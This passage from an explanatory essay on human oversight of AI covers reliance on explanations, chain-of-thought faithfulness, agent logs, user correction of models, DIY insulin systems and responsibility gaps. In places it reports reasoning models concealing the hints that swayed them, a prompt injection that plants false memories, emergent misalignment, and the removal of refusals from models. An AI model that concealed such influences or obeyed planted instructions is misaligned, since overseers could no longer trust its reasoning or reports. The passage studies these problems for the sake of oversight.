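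Whether the person could judge the answer herself mattered much more. People and AI together tended to beat either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same set-up for several tasks. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

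### Explanations from language models

Language models add an explanation to almost every answer, even when nobody asks for one, and can argue fluently for a wrong answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw answers from a fictional model, half of which were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

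| What came with the model's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with bare wrong answers than with bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, as they had for beer reviews. Sources alone worked better, since people agreed with more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. But adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

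Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When the model was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Careful people may open more links, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Even people who opened a source were usually wrong in these cases, although the sources were mostly accurate. In terms of the cost rule, the check took little effort but didn't catch many errors.

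A few of the wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at roughly half. People agreed with 70% of the wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% when it didn't. So a detailed explanation can help readers catch an error if they check the figures.

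*PaperTrail (2026)* describes an interface that lets users ask a language model about research papers and links the claims in its answers to evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model less with this interface than with a comparison interface. But they didn't rely on the model significantly less, so scepticism doesn't necessarily lead users to check its answers.

A system can also give the case against an answer as well as the case for it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answers accepted 54% of the wrong ones and 60% of the right ones. Those who also saw a one-sided explanation accepted 58% and 74%. Those who saw a two-sided explanation accepted 47% and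 68%, which was better on both measures than seeing only the answers. However, each group had only about 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could easily be due to chance.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed their 2024 meta-analysis with a similar one for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53). In the much smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35).

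One finding that did change was that people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. Newer explanations may be more useful, but people may also agree more readily with an AI that gives them, which would raise their scores whenever the AI is better at the task than they are. The analysis can't separate these two possibilities, so it isn't yet good evidence that language models' explanations help people catch errors.

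### Whether written reasoning is a faithful record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. The text is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the answer. An unfaithful chain of thought can still read well, so it is easy to mistake for a record of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers often test whether a model explains its answers faithfully by putting a misleading hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say (2026)* covers 10,506 answers that a hint had swayed, from 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. In 55.4% of these cases the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it didn't acknowledge the hint anywhere.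 Only about a third of the answers mentioned the hint.

Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show ordinary users what appears to be a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. That summary could leave out the hint, just as the answer did.

Even the full text may not reveal which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by how much it changed the model's chance of arriving at its final answer:

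importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

To estimate these chances, they had the model finish the problem 50 times from each point in its reasoning. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark had no effect. The second, about the position of a single point, raised the chance from about 52% to about 94%. The two remarks look much the same, so a reader could hardly have guessed that their effects would differ.

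Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model to do this helped a lot when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. All the reasoning came from small models, and a human mathematician might be better at picking out the important steps. On easier problems, many responses contained no important step, because the model would very probably have given the same answer anyway.

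According to research that Du and colleagues cite, a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model can't solve the problem without it. Such problems may be getting rarer. OpenAI has acknowledged that, compared with earlier models, GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) can do many more tasks without written reasoning, and that its reasoning is substantially harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman (2026) report in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised similar concerns about their own recent models.

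Users can't easily tell a faithful account from an invented one. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 57% of the actual reasoning texts and 83% of the one-sided explanations, which a different model had written afterwards to justify the answer.

Palod and colleagues also conclude that reasoning texts persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures don't support this very well. People who read the reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for people who saw only the answer, but both groups accepted 54% of the wrong ones. So the reasoning may have helped people a little, but it didn't help them reject errors, which is the main reason to show it to someone who has to oversee the system.

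Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. If the AI system refers the office manager to clause 14, and clause 14 gives six months, it doesn't matter to her whether the system used that clause. Faithfulness matters more when she wants to know where the system will fail next, or has to explain why something went wrong. A model that agrees with whatever opinion the question contains will probably do so again, and she won't learn this from an answer that never mentions the opinion.

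### Records of an agent's work

AI agents can produce far more than anyone has time to read. Infobae reported in October 2026, citing a securities filing by Anthropic, that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, and engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work instead of writing it line by line. If a day's code from one engineer took a colleague 20 minutes to review in 2024, reviewing 45 times as much with the same care would take 15 hours.

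A reviewer therefore has to choose what to read, and good records make the choice easier. The agent's plan usually takes the least effort to check, because it is short and the agent has not yet acted on it. If a plan for updating a firm's billing software includes deleting old customer accounts, a reviewer could prevent a serious loss by spending a minute reading it.

After the agent finishes, a change list shows which lines it added, removed or altered. The reviewer can then apply the cost rule to each file. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each changed file has a 2% chance of containing an error, and that a review costs £10 and catches 70% of errors. Reviewing the file that handles payments, where an error would cost £5,000, prevents an average loss of £70. Reviewing the file that sets a button's colour, where an error would cost £20, prevents an average loss of 28 pence.

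Automated tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are easy to repeat, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought of. If the agent misunderstood the task and also wrote the tests, the program may pass them all and still do the wrong thing. A few results that the user has worked out by hand are a better safeguard, because they don't depend on the agent's understanding of the task.

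When work has several stages, it also helps to keep the results of each stage in a form that people can read. *Interpretable Context Methodology* (Van Clief and McDermott, 2026) proposes organising an agent's work in numbered folders. An agent might save its research in the first folder and a draft script based on it in the second. Each result is a plain text file, which a person can read and correct before the next stage begins. The method is meant for sequential work in which a person reviews each stage. It doesn't let agents work in parallel, and somebody has to restart any stage that fails.

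The files in such a system show what the agent produced at each stage, so a reviewer can find out whether an error came from the research or from the script. Fujitsu's full keystroke record served a similar purpose in the dispute at the Lepton post office. But the files do not show how the model arrived at its output, and a false figure in the research file looks just like a true one, so Van Clief and McDermott's claim that "there is nothing to explain because nothing was hidden" is too strong.

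It also matters who keeps the record. An agent's summary of its own work is another explanation, and it may leave things out. A log kept automatically by other software, listing every file the agent opened and every command it ran, is closer to the accounts a steward gave his auditor. Such logs are long and tedious, so they are more useful for settling a particular question than for routine reading.

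### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, people can sometimes verify a result without trusting or understanding the system that produced it. For example, a mathematician or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, precisely enough for a computer to check each step. The computer rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the rules of logic.

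On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. One paper describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in December that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. Readers can therefore be sure that the proofs are correct without knowing how the model found them or whether its written reasoning was faithful. The check takes little effort and catches practically every error in a proof, so it is worth running however reliable the model is.

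The computer checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written, but people still have to read the theorem and decide what it means for them. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, assessed the practical consequences and found in November that the attack doesn't break the US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to encryption that resists quantum computers. These conclusions rest on expert judgement, which readers can't check with Lean.

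Most of the work that people give to AI systems can't be stated as a theorem, so nobody can prove in Lean that an agent understood what an office manager wanted. But she can often check part of the job with little effort and without relying on the agent. If it moves the firm's customer records to a new database, for example, she can count them before and after.

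## Letting users correct and change the tool

A user who finds a mistake can correct that one result or change the tool so that it stops making the mistake. Changing the tool is more useful if the mistake keeps coming back. But it takes more access and knowledge, and a bad change does more damage because it affects every later result.

The table shows five levels at which a driver who hates merging onto fast roads might change her navigation app, if its maker let her.

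| Change | The driver's version | What she needs to see | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Ticks "avoid motorways" | What the setting does, and that it is on | She forgets about it |
| Overriding an output | Picks another route | The alternatives and their costs | The app's choice was better |
| Correcting the reasons | Marks a slip road as closed | The facts behind this route | She is mistaken, or the fact hardly affects the ranking |
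| Retraining | Rates 50 past routes so that the app learns her taste | How routes change on trips she didn't rate | It learns something she didn't mean |
| Rewriting | Edits the code that ranks routes | The code, and tests of the new version | She introduces a bug |

### Settings and an assistant's memory

A setting lets users make only the changes that its designer foresaw. It is also easy to forget, so a driver who turned on "avoid motorways" for one weekend may still be taking slow routes months later.

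AI assistants have added a looser kind of setting, a memory of facts about the user that shapes later answers. ChatGPT's memory had been a list of saved notes that users could read and delete. In April 2025 OpenAI extended it to draw on their past chats as well. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison describes uploading a photograph of his dog and asking for a picture of it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a "Half Moon Bay" sign to the background because he had mentioned the town in earlier chats. In September 2025 Anthropic gave business users of Claude a memory written as a summary that they could read and edit.

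A readable summary makes an error easy to fix once the user has found it. Suppose a user plans a dinner for a vegetarian friend, and the assistant wrongly notes that she is vegetarian herself. She may get meatless recipes for months without wondering why. To catch the mistake, she would need to see which note had influenced a recipe. A lasting memory also gives attackers something to tamper with. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that instructions hidden in a document could plant false memories in ChatGPT that carried over into later conversations.

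### Overriding the answer

People often abandon a forecasting program after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have seen it do better than a person. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect program if they could adjust its forecasts.

In the first study, people estimated how real high school students had ranked on a maths test, in percentiles, and earned more for accurate estimates. They learned that they could use a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

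The second study varied how much its 816 participants could change the model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't change them, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% both for those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles and for those limited to 5, and 68% for those limited to 2.

So people cared whether they could adjust the model but hardly cared by how much. They may accept an adjustable tool even if it gives them little control. Moving every forecast two percentiles in the right direction would reduce the average error only from 17.5 to 15.5. A company could win acceptance for a program by letting staff make adjustments that have almost no effect, and the staff might then accept blame for forecasts they had barely changed.

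In some tools, therefore, small adjustments give users only a feeling of control. Neither users' satisfaction nor their willingness to use a tool can show which tools these are. A better test would count how often a user's change altered the final result in cases where she was right and the tool was wrong.

A limit can still be useful, because people's adjustments aren't always good. In the third study, 818 people made two rounds of ten forecasts. The table shows how far off their second-round forecasts were, by the method they chose.

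| Method | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
| Adjusting the model by up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| Using the model's forecasts unchanged | 18.2 |
| Adjusting the model freely | 20.3 |
| Using only their own forecasts | 24.5 |

People picked their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But the researchers chose at random whether to offer limited or free adjustment, and people offered limited adjustment did better overall.

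These figures partly support the objection that users make tools worse, since forecasts that people could freely adjust were off by about two percentiles more than the model's own. But many people who can't adjust a model ignore it, and their own forecasts were even worse. Adjusting the model also seemed to make people more willing to leave it alone. In the second round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust it chose its unchanged forecasts, compared with 12% of those who hadn't.

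The participants had the same nine facts about each student as the model. A teacher might also know that a student had been ill on the day of the test, and a tight limit on adjustments would then block the most valuable correction. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments may improve accuracy when forecasters have important information that the model lacks.

### Editing a classifier's reasons

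Overriding a tool's answer usually doesn't fix the cause of the mistake. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, an engineer whose email program sorts messages into folders. She wants messages from her colleague Bob to go to the sports folder if they mention hockey. If she just moves one of them there, the move doesn't show whether her reason was that the message mentions hockey or that Bob sent it.

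In explanatory debugging, the program shows the user its reasons for a prediction, and she corrects those reasons directly. Kulesza and colleagues want the explanations to be accurate and complete without overwhelming her. She should be able to make corrections within the explanations, undo any change, and see even small effects of her changes. The program should never disregard her corrections.

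They built a prototype called EluciDebug, which sorts messages about hockey and baseball. It shows the words it uses as a bar chart, and the user can add a word, remove one, or drag its bar up or down. Behind the chart is a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how typical each word is of each topic:

P(word | topic) = (*p* + *F*) / (Σ*p* + Σ*F*)

*F* is the number of times the word appears in the messages already filed under the topic, and *p* is a number of imaginary extra appearances, normally one. The sums run over all the words the program uses. To classify a message, the program combines these probabilities for the message's words and accounts for how many messages each folder holds.

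In an invented example, the program uses ten words, which together appear 40 times in the hockey messages and 40 times in the baseball messages. "Goalie" appears once in hockey and never in baseball. The probability of "goalie" is then 2/50, or 4%, for hockey and 1/50, or 2%, for baseball, so the word favours hockey by two to one. If the user drags the hockey bar for "goalie" up until *p* is 9, its probability for hockey rises to 10/58, or about 17%, and the word favours hockey by more than eight to one.

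As she files more messages, *F* grows, and her nine imaginary appearances would count for less if *p* stayed fixed. EluciDebug therefore increases *p* in proportion to *F*. Bad corrections keep their influence as well as good ones, so the undo button is important.

The researchers tested the prototype with 77 people who had little programming experience. Participants had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible, starting from ten labelled messages. Forty used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages. The EluciDebug group labelled fewer messages (47 on average, compared with 182) but had better classifiers, with an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77. (F1 runs from 0 to 1, and is high only if a classifier finds most of the messages on a topic and wrongly includes few others.) The EluciDebug group also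 scored 15.8 out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, while the other group scored 10.4.

But the result depended on how many words the classifier used, and EluciDebug started with only ten. When the researchers rebuilt everyone's classifiers using all the words in the labelled messages, the people who had only labelled messages scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. So editing reasons seems most useful when examples are scarce, as they would be for Alice at the start of a new project. If she already has hundreds of messages to label, labelling them may work better.

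Even the EluciDebug group understood only part of the program. They did well on questions about words, but averaged 1.8 out of 8 on questions about the effect of folder size, although the explanation covered it. A user who doesn't understand that effect might keep adjusting words to fix a mistake caused by an overfull folder.

### Concept bottleneck models

A naive Bayes classifier is simple enough to show in full, but a neural network that grades X-rays has no list of words to edit. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a way to give a network something similar. They split it into two stages:

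*ĉ* = *g*(*x*), then *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*)

The first stage, *g*, turns the X-ray *x* into ratings *ĉ* of concepts that a radiologist would recognise, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space. The second stage, *f*, predicts the severity of the arthritis, *ŷ*, from those ratings alone. Because of this bottleneck, a radiologist can change a rating and see exactly how the predicted severity changes.

Suppose the grade is 0.6 times the rating for narrowing plus 0.4 times the rating for spurs (the weights are invented). If the network rates both at 2, the grade is 2. A radiologist who sees that the apparent spur is a flaw in the image can set the spur rating to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.2.

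In tests on knee X-rays, this design was about as accurate as an ordinary network. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut its typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale with four grades. Koh and colleagues made these corrections by copying the true ratings from the dataset rather than having a radiologist enter them, so the test simulated a user who always knows the right value.

They also found that correct ratings made one model's grades slightly worse. They had trained that model mainly to get the final grade right, with little emphasis on the concepts, so its ratings matched the named concepts less well. A control labelled "bone spurs" is misleading if the number behind it stands partly for something else. Users can't tell this from the label, so the developer has to test what happens when people make correct changes.

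Studies with real users have been less encouraging than the simulations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a concept model. Seven of them changed concept values a total of 93 times, but only 14 of the changes altered the model's diagnosis. The changes often improved the accuracy of the concepts but not of the diagnoses. Furby and colleagues conclude that the model was mostly insensitive to the concepts that people adjusted. However, the group was very small, and participants made some changes to see how the model would react.

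*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger studies, with 705 people. Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". Others told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The table shows how often people were right.

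| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

Being able to edit the concepts added almost nothing to seeing them. One reason is that about a third of the people who could edit them never did. Without those people, accuracy on the sparrows rose to 86%, significantly better than with the model's answer alone. But people who use the controls may be more careful. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because leaving out people who never edited made no difference for emails. Care may help more, though, when the clues are plainly visible on a bird than when people have to decide whether an email sounds urgent.

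People also left most of the model's mistakes alone. They changed 33% of the concepts it got wrong on the sparrows and 22% on the emails. On the sparrows, they wrongly changed only 5% of the correct concepts, so the concern that users make tools worse is weaker here than the concern that they underuse the controls.

Developers still tend to use simulation to measure how correctable a model is. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list of concepts with a written caption that people can edit. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the kinds of image the model most often got wrong. But the researchers took that concept from the correct class, so a person making the same edit would already need to know the answer, or at least a telling detail.

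Corrections also take time. *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that concept bottleneck models often need many corrections before they perform well. In a standard model, each correction applies to only one case. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) adds a memory that stores corrections and reuses them on similar cases. This saves work, but it also spreads mistaken corrections to cases the user never looked at.

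### Retraining, and owning a model's weights

Retraining a model on one task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. Someone who retrains a model therefore needs to compare the old and new versions on a wide range of tasks, including ones that seem unrelated to the change.

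The companies behind the strongest models keep the weights private and decide how the models change. Other developers let anyone download the weights. A user with a copy can retrain it or build it into her own software. She can also leave it as it is, which protects her from the kind of unannounced overnight change a navigation company could make.

The owner of a downloadable model gives up some capability in return. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that in December the best downloadable model trailed the best closed models available to the public by about three months. That gap hardly matters to a firm sorting invoices, but it could matter a good deal to a team defending a network against attackers with newer models. The owner also has to pay for computers and for people who can maintain the model.

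The owner of a downloaded model can change almost everything about it but can see little of how it works, because its weights are billions of unlabelled numbers. Postmasters using Horizon were in nearly the opposite position, since they could often see that a figure was wrong but had no way to change it.

Owners can also remove a model's safeguards. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as for help building a weapon. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues largely stopped 13 downloadable models from refusing by erasing a single pattern from each model's internal activity. If someone later finds a dangerous use for such a model, its developer can't recall the downloaded copies.

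One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training data. The resulting models resisted a good deal of further training on such material, but they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

The objection about safeguards is serious for models that could help with a large attack, because one owner could make changes that hurt many people and that nobody could undo. But it is a poor reason to stop a driver from changing how her app ranks routes. For cases in between, it makes sense to ask who a bad change would hurt and how quickly someone could reverse it.

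### Putting tools to one's own purposes

People can also make a tool their own by using it in ways its designer didn't plan, without changing how it works. Researchers who study how people use computers call this appropriation, a term that also covers modifying the tool.

The social critic Ivan Illich gave a political version of the idea in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). He called a tool convivial if anybody could easily use it, as often or as seldom as they liked, for purposes they had chosen themselves. The telephone was one of his examples, because callers can say what they want to anyone they choose. But callers couldn't see into the telephone network or change it, so a tool can be convivial in Illich's sense and still be opaque. He also thought that institutions could take away people's freedom to use a tool, for example through licensing that reserves dental drills for dentists.

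An AI writing assistant is a harder case than the telephone because it suggests what to say, even though its users choose what to write about. In Jakesch's experiment, people tended to express opinions that matched their assistant's bias.

Paul Dourish applied the idea to office software in *The Appropriation of Interactive Technologies* (2003). He discussed Placeless Documents, a system from the research centre Xerox PARC in which people organised documents by attaching their own properties to them instead of putting each one in a single folder. One person could label a report "budget" and a colleague could label it "read by Friday". This suits individuals well, but people who work together also need to understand each other's arrangements.

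Alan Dix's *Designing for Appropriation* (2007) recommends leaving some features open to interpretation, making the system's workings visible, and exposing the intentions behind it. Knowing those intentions helps users change a tool without defeating its safeguards. A nurse who knows that a program logs her out to protect patients' records can look for a workaround that still protects them. If she thinks the program is just badly designed, she may stick her password to the screen.

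In *Malleable Software* (2025), Geoffrey Litt and colleagues at the research lab Ink & Switch argue for a gentle slope from using software to changing it. Spreadsheets have one, since people can start by typing in numbers and learn formulas later. AI models that write code could make the slope much gentler, but Litt and colleagues point out that these models help less when apps are closed to changes. People who can ask an AI agent to change a program also no longer have to understand it first, so they may end up with a tool that fits their needs perfectly but that they can't repair.

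### The insulin systems that patients built

People with type 1 diabetes have put user-made tools to an especially demanding test. Their bodies make little or no insulin, so they have to supply it themselves, day and night. Too little lets their blood glucose rise, and too much can make them lose consciousness.

Dana Lewis, an American with diabetes, worried that she would sleep through the alarm on her glucose sensor. She and her partner, Scott Leibrand, first built a louder alarm. They then developed an algorithm that linked the sensor to an insulin pump and adjusted the dose automatically, before any company sold such a system. According to The Hospitalist (2022), they made the code and all related materials public in 2015 so that anyone could build their own, and thousands of people now use open-source systems.

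The OpenAPS algorithm takes a new glucose reading about every five minutes, predicts where the level is heading, and raises or lowers the flow of insulin. Because its designers expected parts of the system to fail, each change to the flow expires after about half an hour, so if the connection drops, the pump returns to the rate the user programmed. Users can also read a short reason for each decision. AndroidAPS, a phone app that uses the algorithm, requires new users to complete a series of stages before they can let it control the pump by itself.

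Burnside and colleagues (2022), in *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*, tested a modified version of AndroidAPS in the CREATE randomised trial. At four sites in New Zealand, they assigned 44 people to the open-source system and 53 to an insulin pump with a glucose sensor but no automatic dosing. The participants were 48 children and 49 adults, aged 7 to 70.

The main measure was the share of time that people's glucose stayed between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre. Over 24 weeks, time in range rose from 61.2% to 71.2% with the open-source system and fell from 57.7% to 54.5% in the other group, according to the American College of Physicians' summary, *In T1DM, open-source automated insulin delivery increased glucose time in target* (2023). After adjustment, the difference between the groups was 14 percentage points, or nearly three and a half hours a day. Lewis, who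 was also an investigator on the trial, told Drug Topics in *Automated insulin delivery systems safe for type 1 diabetics* that people who started with the least time in range improved most.

Nobody in either group had severe low blood glucose or ketoacidosis, a dangerous condition caused by a lack of insulin. Two people left the open-source group because of connectivity problems. But the trial was too small to rule out rare dangers. Even with no severe events among 44 people, the true risk over 24 weeks could be nearly 7%.

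Because the comparison group had no automatic dosing, the trial can't show that the patients' system is better than a commercial one. Evidence comparing the two is limited. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* describes a British study in which 30 people with home-built systems spent 78.5% of the time in range, compared with 68.2% for 38 people with a commercial system. But participants weren't randomly assigned, and people who build their own systems may manage their diabetes more closely. *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"* (Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023) discusses a randomised trial of AndroidAPS in 20 people, which had results similar to those of commercial systems.

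CREATE also doesn't show that people benefit from building the tool themselves. AJMC's *CREATE Trial Data Add to Support of Open-Source AID Use in T1D* (2022) notes that most participants had little or no experience with automated delivery. They used a system that other patients had designed. The trial is a good counterexample to the claim that users only make tools worse, because a group of users made one that worked for strangers. It is still a single success, and home-made devices that their inventors gave up on are not tested in trials.

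People who set up a system themselves have also improved. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop, another open-source system, on their own or with help from the community's materials. Their time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The study had no comparison group, and participants were already managing their diabetes well.

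In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned patients about unauthorised devices after someone using a combination of them received too much insulin and needed medical help. The early systems also depended on older Medtronic pumps that accepted radio commands from other devices. That weakness let patients take control of their own pumps, but it could also have let a stranger nearby change the settings, and Medtronic recalled the pumps that year.

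A better design would give the owner access while keeping strangers out, but the owner would still have to do work that a manufacturer normally does, such as installing the software correctly, keeping it up to date, and noticing when it goes wrong. The owner's doctor may not be able to help much. The American College of Physicians quoted a commentary saying that, because the FDA hadn't approved the open-source systems, clinicians had to be willing to learn from the patients who used them.

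## When a user answers for what a tool does

Someone who sets up her own insulin system chooses the algorithm, sets its limits and decides when to trust it. If a dose goes wrong, it is fairly clear that her decisions are the ones to examine. Most people, though, rely on tools that a company built and can change without asking them. Philosophers disagree about whether a user should answer for the harm such a tool causes, and even about whether anyone can.

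### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. We normally blame an operator for what her machine does because she can predict and control it. If it goes wrong although she followed the instructions, we blame the manufacturer. But some machines keep learning after they leave the factory, so their later behaviour depends on what happens to them in use, which neither the manufacturer nor the operator can foresee. Matthias concluded that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be fairly blamed for the harm it causes. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person seems fairly responsible.

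Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use hiring to describe a gap in responsibility. If Herbert, a human resources manager, turns down April because she is a Black woman, he is plainly to blame. If his company's program instead screens applicants by itself and ranks April last for the same reason, she suffers the same wrong, but no person has rejected her.

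She might blame the people who built or bought the program, but dozens may have contributed to it, and perhaps none was careless. It could even be the least biased program anyone knows how to build. Developers often can't test for bias properly because they lack data on characteristics such as sexual orientation, and overall statistics can hide a bias. The table gives an invented example.

| Applicants who passed | Women | Men | Total |
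|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| White | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| Total | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

An auditor finds that women and men passed at the same rate, 30%, and that Black and white applicants did too. But Black women passed only half as often as white women.

Baum and colleagues give two reasons for wanting someone to be responsible. A manager who expects blame for a bad decision has an incentive to take care. April also seems entitled to an apology and amends from someone, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, because people set up the program that harmed her. They accept that a responsibility gap may be tolerable when little is at stake, as with film recommendations, or when self-driving cars are much safer than human drivers and leave no time for a person to step in. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human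 Control*, cites philosophers who deny that responsibility gaps exist and others who question whether they are bad in themselves.

One remedy is to have the program only make recommendations and let Herbert decide. Suppose the program's bias leads it to recommend rejecting April. An accreditation body has approved the program, so Herbert reasonably believes it is fair and follows its recommendation. He knows he is rejecting April, but he can't know that he is discriminating against her.

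In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) uses this case to separate three senses of "responsible". A person is accountable if it is fair to blame or praise him, and answerable if he is in a position to explain or justify what he did. An action is attributable to him if it reflects his own values. Herbert isn't accountable for the discrimination, because he had no way of knowing about it. He isn't answerable for it, because he can only repeat what the program advised. It isn't attributable to him either, because following the advice reveals no prejudice. So putting a person in charge of the decision provides somebody to blame, though perhaps unfairly.

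### Owning a process one did not build

Many writers on AI explain what Herbert lacks using a theory of human responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They called such a process a mechanism.

Fischer and Ravizza focused on the process because of a puzzle the philosopher Harry Frankfurt raised. Suppose a scientist has secretly fitted a voter with a device that will make her vote for candidate A if she starts to lean towards B. She decides on A by herself, and the device never switches on. She couldn't have voted for B, yet she still seems responsible for her vote. Fischer and Ravizza explain this by looking at the process that actually produced the vote, which was her ordinary deliberation. That kind of deliberation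 could have led her to vote differently if she'd had a good reason to. If the device had produced her vote, no reason would have made a difference.

Reasons-responsiveness is a fairly lenient condition. The process has to enable the person to recognise relevant reasons in many circumstances, but it only has to lead her to act on them in some. Someone who knows she should stop gossiping but usually carries on is still responsible. Veluwenkamp points out that an addict whose craving is truly irresistible is not responsible, because reasons to stop have no effect on what she does.

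Mechanism ownership is the condition that the person has taken responsibility for the process. It is meant to exclude actions that result from brainwashing or secret manipulation, even if the implanted process responds well to reasons. But everyone's way of thinking comes largely from their genes and upbringing. Fischer and Ravizza held that people make it their own, mostly while growing up, by coming to recognise that their choices affect the world and to accept that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. They must also hold this view of themselves because of appropriate evidence.

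If we extend this to tools, Herbert needn't have written the hiring program to own its results. He would have to regard the shortlist as his doing, accept that applicants may hold it against him, and have good evidence that he controls it. That evidence is hard to get when the program is opaque, and signing a form to accept responsibility doesn't provide it. Postmasters had to sign off Horizon's figures too, and that clearly didn't make the figures their own.

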